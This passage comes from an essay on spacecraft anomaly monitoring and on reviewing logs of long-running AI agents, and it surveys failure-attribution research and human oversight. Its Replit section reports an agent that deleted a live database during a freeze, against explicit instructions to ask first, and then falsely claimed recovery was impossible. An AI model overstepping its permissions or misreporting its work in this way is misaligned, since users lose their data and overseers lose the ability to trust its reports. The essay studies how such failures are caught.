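However, it is unrealistic to treat the readings as independent. On a warm Martian day, many temperatures are high together, heaters run for less time, the battery stays fuller and activities start earlier. In the extreme case where all 40 readings leave their 95 percent ranges on the same days, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day falls from 87 percent to 5 percent. The average is still two false alarms a day, but all 40 occur together on one day in 20. An operator who sees 40 alarms may think the spacecraft is in serious trouble when only the weather has changed.

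With the 99.9 percent ranges, the chance of a false alarm across 40 readings is at most 4 percent (40 times 0.1 percent), however the readings are related. If they are related, the true chance can be much lower. Checking each range separately also ignores how the readings fit together. A cold heater and a full battery may each be normal, but together they are suspicious if the heater supposedly ran all morning.

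### When a wide range hides a fault

Accepting more outcomes as normal can make faults look normal too. The table shows this for a single reading, and adaptive software makes the problem worse. If Perseverance's equipment is colder than predicted, the planner can extend the heating and start the activity later. A weakening heater might then produce the same slightly late but successful day as a cold morning. Castano and colleagues built their tools partly because onboard decisions may hide the anomaly that caused them.

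One answer is to make the range depend on what the spacecraft did. Suppose a camera uses about 10 watt-hours on an ordinary pass and about 30 when it photographs a plume. With a single range from 8 to 33, 30 watt-hours would look normal on any pass. If the event records show no plume, the range should be narrow, around 10, and 30 would fall outside it. The clusters in the Neptune study make this kind of comparison possible.

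The predictions can also be misused. When there are thousands of them, an operator can often find one that resembles the telemetry, and may pick a cluster in which a fault looks like the spacecraft's choice. It would be safer to choose the cluster from the recorded decisions first, and only then compare the other measurements. How often each outcome occurs also matters. An outcome with a 2 percent chance is unremarkable if it occurs once, but three in a row would have a chance of 8 in a million if the passes were independent.

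A single prediction can also hide faults if it is too pessimistic. If a ground model predicts a minimum battery charge of 45 percent for a rover that normally stays above 60, a day when a fault drains the battery to 50 still looks better than predicted. A range based on the rover's actual behavior would catch the fault. Perseverance's conservative power model could conceal a loss in this way, although none of the JPL accounts reports that it has. A model can also be too optimistic, as Voyager 1's team found when a heater that fit its power estimates triggered the fault protection.

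Safety limits should stay fixed when the predictions change. Perseverance's planners must keep the battery at or above 40 percent, whatever the simulations show, and a mission can also forbid certain activities from overlapping. Such limits catch dangerous states even if someone has set the predicted range badly. Operators still have to look at trends, because a slow deterioration can go unnoticed until it reaches a limit.

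### From a surprise to a changed rule

A team that changes what it accepts as normal after a surprise needs to record why. JPL does this in Incident Surprise Anomaly reports, or ISAs. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* examined 1,580 of them, written between 1977 and 1991 for the Voyager missions and the Venus orbiter Magellan, and classified 38 percent of the errors as human. A team can file an ISA without assuming that the spacecraft has broken, and the report may lead to a correction in how people operate it.

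After the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA's *Mission Assurance During Mars Climate Orbiter Operations (1999)* (2000) recommended that every flight project track its anomalies on ISAs after launch and follow each one until it is resolved. A similar NASA procedure, the *Spacecraft Orbital Anomaly Report (SOAR) System*, shows the usual steps. A named person investigates and records the cause, if it can be determined. Managers approve a correction, and the report closes only when the work is complete.

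JPL sets stricter conditions for a related record, the problem/failure report. The analysis has to address the problem, the correction has to address the analysis, and the item has to pass the test it failed. JPL also marks a closed report with a "Red Flag" when the possible effect is serious and the team is unsure that the correction works. That seems sensible, since readers might otherwise assume from a closed report that somebody understood the problem.

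Waldram counted 159 ISAs on Perseverance between October 2023 and March 2025. Under a broad definition, 25 of them were due to the planner and the new way of working, and six of those 25 concerned failed activities. He attributes 3.5 of the six to flaws in the heating information, 1.5 to the flight software and one to a ground process. One failure is split between categories because it had more than one cause. None of the 25 made the team go back to fixed sequences, and far more of them came from problems caught on the ground than from problems on the rover.

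These figures support Chien's judgment that the planner has caused very few anomalies in flight. But they come from the people who built and run it, and they include only what someone noticed and wrote down. If the planner worked around a weak heater and still finished the day's activities, there might be no report.

The heating flaws show how a surprise can change later plans. Some activities could start only within a short period. If the equipment took longer to warm than the model predicted, the activity missed that period and the planner dropped it. The team traced this to the way it prepared heating information for the planner, and changed the ground tools. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the planning tool now adds a placeholder that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes and begins heating sooner. This uses some extra energy on every day with such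 an activity, including days when the original plan would have worked.

Teams can also change what people do instead of changing the software. Before the planner's first release, testers found 57 anomalies. For each, the project chose to fix the software or use a workaround, such as a new flight rule, which tells operators what they may or may not command. A rule avoids the risk of new code, but somebody has to remember it. Hazelrig and colleagues recall that when Perseverance was being prepared for landing, software could check only about 60 of the rover's roughly 800 flight rules, and people had to check the rest.

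Sometimes only the operators' mental model needs correcting. Experienced operators expected the planner to save energy by grouping activities that needed the same heaters, and they were surprised by schedules that seemed foolish. The planner was working as designed, because it does not look for the best schedule. Hazelrig's team taught operators to expect most activities to start as early as their time windows allowed, even when that wasted energy. The team also gave them a ground tool for adjusting the windows, so that the earliest permitted time would more often be a good one.

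## Reviewing what a long-running AI agent did

Perseverance's operators learn each day which of the permitted choices their rover made. People who give long jobs to AI agents are in a similar position. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool such as a search engine or a command line, and using the result to choose the next action. It can do this for hours without anyone watching.

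The owner of a long-running AI agent can later read the agent log, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) likens this record to the execution traces that programmers inspect when ordinary software goes wrong.

The log matters because an agent can fail without producing an error message. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) describe agents that stopped before finishing a task and still ended with a fluent reply. They recorded 660 runs in which an agent served simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and only 64 succeeded. When they asked a second language model to identify the failed runs, it labeled 99 percent of all runs as failures, including most of the successful ones.

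### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Replit's online service writes and runs code from a user's descriptions. The agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent had clear instructions at the time. Analytics India Magazine quotes a file that read, "No more changes without explicit permission," and a rule that the agent should show every proposed change before making it. SaaStr counts eleven more warnings in capital letters.

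In a post of 18 July, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin says the deletion happened at the end of the previous day's work. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project and asked the agent whether it had really deleted everything during a freeze. Neither account gives a time of day, so he could have discovered it anywhere from minutes to most of a day after it happened.

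The agent wrote that it had run a command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty and assumed the command was safe. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the published statements contain no independent evidence for the agent's explanation.

When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that restored an earlier checkpoint of the whole project, including the database. Lemkin tried it and wrote that it had worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's own post is the better source.

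SaaStr calls the false answer a deception, though it puts "lied" in quotation marks. It also points out that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Without that information, an agent could easily give a confident wrong answer, so the answer alone does not show that the agent was trying to hide anything.

Masad announced on 20 July that, as the main remedy, Replit would automatically keep the development database separate from the live application's database. Replit also improved the rollback feature, gave the agent access to the documentation, and added a mode in which a user can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to Replit's current documentation, the separation is standard for published applications.

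### A freeze that existed only in words

Cockpit research helps explain the surprise. Replit had no mode that prevented the system from making changes, though the term "code freeze" suggests one. SaaStr writes that the platform could not enforce a real freeze, so the freeze was only a written instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

Lemkin partly knew this. In the same post of 18 July, he complained that the agent constantly ignored freezes. But he had not understood how much damage an ignored freeze could do, because he mistakenly thought the version he was working on had its own database. Nothing had happened earlier to correct this belief.

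Separating the databases is a good remedy because, like a spacecraft's stored fault response, it works whether or not anyone is paying attention, and it does not depend on the agent obeying an instruction. The planning mode is weaker protection. SaaStr doubts that it would enforce a freeze, since a user who wants some changes made has to leave that mode.

David Woods, who studied cockpit automation surprises with Nadine Sarter, applies that research to AI agents in the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025). He warns that agents, like strong and silent cockpit automation, can act on a mistaken model of the world. He traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about literal-minded machines in 1950.

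The Replit case only partly fits this account. If the agent's explanation was true, it acted on a mistaken belief that the database was empty. But a literal-minded machine would have obeyed the freeze. The agent had been told to ask first, whatever it believed about the database, but it acted without asking.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Lemkin knew what had gone wrong as soon as he saw the missing data. Often a reviewer knows only that the final result is bad and has to search the log for the cause. Researchers have tested whether software, usually another language model, can find it. They test the software on logs in which people have marked the decisive error, which is roughly the earliest step after which the run could no longer succeed.

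Much of this work began with Who&When, a set of 184 logs published in 2025. Each log records a team of agents failing at a task and is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, and people designed the teams in the other 58. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the first methods identified the exact step in 25.5 percent of the logs from algorithm-assembled teams and 8.8 percent of those from human-designed teams. Always choosing the last step would have been right for 12 percent of the logs from human-designed teams.

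The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that without these inputs, reviewers cannot reliably find the error in at least 21 percent of the cases. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, includes the inputs for 220 failed runs from three agent systems.

They then compared several ways of reading a log:

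| Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log at once | 28.1% |
| Model reads one step at a time | 16.7% |
| Model repeatedly picks the half that contains the error | 12.9% |
| An agent moves around the log and looks things up | 30.3% |
| The same, and it can also rerun the system from a suspect step | 33.3% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, the fourth method's accuracy at identifying the responsible step fell from 30 to 17 percent. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell less, from 66 to 54 percent. An agent's role often suggests that it was responsible even when the log has little detail, but choosing between two steps by the same agent depends on what information it had at each one.

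The models in these tests also had the correct answer to the task. Without it, the fourth method's accuracy dropped to 26.1 percent. A person reviewing an agent's work often doesn't have the correct answer, since producing it was the agent's job. Knowing the answer can also encourage hindsight bias.

### Listing every error

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) gave models the broader task of listing all the errors in a log, with the location and type of each. Their 148 logs came from a team of agents searching for information and from a single agent fixing software. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors in them.

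The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent overall for getting both the place and the type right, with 18 percent on the search logs and 5 percent on the software logs. Scores fell as the logs got longer. The software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, and three of the eight models could not process the longest ones.

Many of the errors in TRAIL are small. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow an instruction make up 42 percent of them, and the researchers provoked some by giving the software agent extra rules. A model with a low score therefore did not necessarily miss nine out of ten serious errors. Still, the low scores show that in 2025 nobody could rely on a model to list the errors in a long log.

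### Better scores in 2026

Scores on TRAIL have since risen considerably. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, checked each step separately, sometimes with context from neighboring steps, and added a few checks of the whole run. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 62 percent of the errors it reported on the search logs had the right place and type, as did 64 percent on the software logs. When the same model read each log all at once, the figures were 15 percent and 1 percent.

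The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, so they have an interest in the result. Their measure also favors a cautious checker, because it is the share of *reported* errors that match the human labels. A checker that reported only two of the ten errors in a log, both correctly, would score 100 percent. Another of their measures also counts missed errors, but it compares only the types of error, not their locations. It gave scores of 0.55 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

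Reading one step at a time did badly on TraceElephant, and reading the whole log worked better. The difference in the tasks probably explains much of this. A person can often spot a wrongly formatted command by looking at that command alone. But to decide whether a mistake caused the run to fail, they have to know what happened later and whether another agent was supposed to catch the mistake.

Naagarajan and Streif put the best published figures on Who&When as of October 2026 at 52 percent for the automatically assembled teams and 28 percent for the others. *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, reaches 29.1 percent on the second group.

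The highest score is for finding errors that researchers planted. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a mistake. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly simple program on 6,257 of these failures and their labels. It compares the words and word fragments in each step and ranks the steps by how suspicious they look. On logs it had not seen, it picked the step with the mistake 91 percent of the time. On TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally, the same method reached 27 percent after training on that set.

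Log length explains some of the gap. The logs with planted errors average about six steps and TraceElephant's average 27, so a random guess would be right several times more often on the planted errors. The training set was also much larger. But an inserted mistake may differ in style from the surrounding text, and a program that compares words could learn to detect that difference. The 27 percent figure is more relevant to someone reviewing real agents.

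The table brings together the strongest results. The scores are not comparable across rows, because the logs and the tasks differ.

| Logs | What counts as correct | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Exact decisive step | 52% | Naagarajan and Streif |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | Exact decisive step | 29% | *FALAT* |
| TraceElephant | Exact decisive step | 33% | Chen and colleagues |
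| Planted errors | Exact decisive step | 91% | Duan and colleagues |
| TRAIL, search logs | Place and type of each reported error | 62% | Madvil and colleagues |
| TRAIL, software logs | Place and type of each reported error | 64% | Madvil and colleagues |

An estimate that falls close to the decisive step can still help a person who will read that part of the log anyway. FALAT came within five steps of it in up to 53 percent of the harder Who&When logs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), tested on other logs, did so in 73 percent. This saves more reading in longer logs. Five steps either side is an eleven-step window, or about 40 percent of a 27-step log but about 1 percent of a 1,000-step log.

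When a model names a step close to the labeled one, it may not always be wrong. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that some models name the step where an error became visible, whereas the labels mark the earlier decision that caused it.

### Whether a decisive step exists

All these scores are based on the assumption that a single step caused each failed run to fail. Naagarajan and Streif checked this assumption on 596 failures from their airline and shop agents. For each run, they worked out what the database should have looked like at the end. They then looked for the first change by the agent after which the correct actions could no longer produce that result.

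They found such a step in only 66 of the failures, or 11 percent. In the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible. By convention, those failures are labeled at the point where the agent stopped, which is usually the end of the log. This is why always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on three of their sets of logs.

The share varies widely between tasks. With the same model, it was 2 percent for the shop and 36 percent for the airline. It was 87 percent for another model handling telephone-company customers. A reviewer of the shop logs would therefore do better to ask why the agent stopped than to look for a fatal mistake.

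Other logs contain too many possible causes of a failure. Of 143 TRAIL logs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81 percent contained more than one marked error, with an average of four. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 68 percent of 2,790 runs by research agents. Because errors are common, finding one in a log does not show that it caused the failure.

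The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agent's decisions. *AgentStepper* (2026) used the log of an agent that had tried to repair a software library in a study of a debugging tool. The agent failed because a bug in the program around the model kept it from applying its changes. A reviewer who looked only for bad reasoning would have missed the bug, much as someone might have blamed Deep Space 1's planner when a confirmation sent to it was lost.

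### How well people read agent logs

There is less evidence on human reviewers. Chen and colleagues had experts label the TraceElephant logs independently before discussing them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible agent. They could settle their differences by talking, but a reviewer working alone would presumably have chosen a different step fairly often.

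A better display seems to help people review an agent's work. In a study of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for watching long-running agents, eight people answered questions about two logs, one in AgentGUI and one in an ordinary dashboard. They got 93 percent of the answers right with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard. They were also faster with AgentGUI, by 74 seconds per question when they had to find out what files the agent had produced.

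Eight people is a very small group, and most of the questions required them to look something up. Someone who can find the list of files quickly may still not notice that the agent should never have created one of them. None of these studies measured how many important errors a person catches in a full day's log without knowing beforehand that something went wrong.

### Two hundred hours of reading a day

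Suppose a company runs fifty agents around the clock, and each takes 60 actions an hour. In a day they take

50 × 60 × 24 = 72,000 actions.

At ten seconds per action, reading them all would take 200 hours, a full working day for 25 people.

Ten seconds is fairly fast. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained annotators each reviewed 20 logs containing about 8,800 actions and claims, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each action or claim. TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per log, which averaged 13 recorded operations, or more than two and a half minutes per operation. They were classifying errors in detail, which a reviewer might not need to do, but at their speed, reviewing the company's daily log would take more than 3,000 hours.

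Now suppose that seven of the day's 72,000 actions matter, and that the company reads a random sample. If it reads 1 percent, the chance that the sample includes any of the seven is

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07.

| Share read | Time at 10 seconds each | Chance of including at least one | Chance of including all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 h | 7% | almost 0 |
| 4% | 8 h | 25% | almost 0 |
| 35% | 70 h | 95% | under 0.1% |
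| 90% | 180 h | almost 100% | 48% |

These are the chances that an important action is on the reader's screen. If the reader recognizes such an action four times out of five, the 7 percent chance that it is displayed becomes a 5.5 percent chance that the reader catches it.

Random samples are good for estimating how often agents make common mistakes, but poor for finding rare ones. To find rare mistakes, the company would do better to start with actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace, such as deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. If these are 2 percent of all actions, there are 1,440 of them a day, and one person can read them in four hours. If five of the seven important actions are in this group, that person will see all five.

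The other two might be steps that look harmless, such as misreading a contract that later work depends on. The reader could find some of these by working backward from a bad result, but only if the bad result is noticeable.

Software can also select which logs people read. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activity during a run with its activity during successful runs. They set it to flag 10 percent of good runs. If 1 percent of runs fail, only 6 percent of its alerts will be real failures. In 1,000 runs, a reviewer would read about 105 flagged logs and find about six of the ten failures. The reviewer would skip nearly nine-tenths of the logs but miss about four failures.

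Software that sorts the logs can mislead a reviewer, much as cockpit automation can mislead a crew. Woods cites a 2025 re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, led by Michael Rayo, which found that one automated system can hide the misbehavior of another and that missed and false alerts can mislead a crew's diagnosis. A reviewer who reads only what a filter selects depends on it in the same way, and needs a way to check what it left out. The small random sample is useful for this because it is drawn from all the logs.

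### A delay that people choose

The comparison with spacecraft is closest when people review an agent's work, because the reviewer, like a spacecraft controller, learns of an action only after it has taken effect. Distance and antenna schedules delay the controller, but an agent's log is usually available within seconds, and the delay lasts until somebody reads and understands it.

Suppose an agent emails customers the wrong price at 6 p.m., and its owner opens the log at 9 the next morning. Almost all of that 15-hour delay comes from the owner's choice of when to check. The choice may have been sensible, since the agent was meant to save the owner's attention. The owner could shorten the delay by checking in the evening, or could require approval before the agent sends any message.

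Approval is rarely practical for a distant spacecraft. Voyager 1 would have to wait two days for an answer to each request, while an agent whose reviewer is at a desk might wait two minutes. But if each of the 1,440 outward-facing actions in the example needed 30 seconds of thought, approving them would take the company's staff 12 hours a day, and tired people might start approving without looking. It makes sense to reserve approval for actions that nobody can undo.

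The software also has to enforce the approval. Lemkin already had a rule that the agent must ask before changing anything, but the agent could run the command without an answer.

The owner often also decides whether an action can be undone. A system can save a checkpoint, a copy of its state, and return to it later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this works only if the copy covers everything that depends on the restored state, and that it cannot reverse effects outside the system. For example, restoring a database will not recall a sent email or undo what another program did after reading the wrong data.

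Rolling back can also destroy evidence. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards later changes, including the context of the conversation with the agent. Anyone who wants to know why the agent acted as it did should therefore copy the log first, much as the Deep Space 1 team queried its stalled software before shutting it down.

### Running a copy again

Reviewers of agents have a large advantage over the engineers who investigated NEAR with an imperfect simulator, because a company can often run a copy of the same agent from the same point a hundred times in an afternoon.

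Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a rerun of the agent may diverge from the original run as early as the first step. If the agent takes a harmful action in one run out of ten, there is a 12 percent chance that the action will not appear in any of twenty reruns, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

A reviewer who reruns the agent many times learns more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the reviewer suspects that a misleading error message led the agent to delete a file. If the agent deletes the file in 12 of 40 runs with the message and 2 of 40 without it, the message very probably makes deletion more likely. The message still may not have caused the deletion in the original run, since the agent sometimes deletes the file without it.

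A rerun also needs the same environment as the original run. Web pages change, other agents send different messages, and files may have been altered. Chen and colleagues provided a working copy of each system alongside their logs, and even then rerunning raised the accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Most reviewers will have a less complete copy.

### The agent's own explanation

A reviewer can also ask the agent why it did something, which nobody could do with MAVEN. The answer is easy to get and often useful, but it is weaker evidence than a voltage reading. Although a spacecraft's battery sensor can be faulty, it measures the battery independently of the software that uses the reading. The same model that made the agent's decision also writes the explanation, usually from the same log, and it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

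An agent's claim can be mistaken for a test result. Analytics India Magazine reported that the Replit deletion could not be reversed and that "the AI's own logs confirmed" this, but the logs contained the agent's statement that recovery was impossible, with no record of a failed recovery attempt.

The reasoning recorded in an agent's log may be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

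An AI system's explanations may not help people make better decisions. Woods's slides list a study in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and an AI system. The slides give the finding in one line, without figures, so it is more a reason for caution than a general result.

Reviewers can give more weight to the parts of the log that the model did not write. A tool's output, recorded by the tool, is closer to telemetry than the agent's summary of it. But *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* warns that real logs may have missing entries and incomplete tool results. Records kept by other systems are better still, because neither the agent nor its logging software produced them. A reviewer can check an email against the mail server. If a database was deleted, the reviewer can check the provider's list of backups or try to restore one, as Lemkin did.
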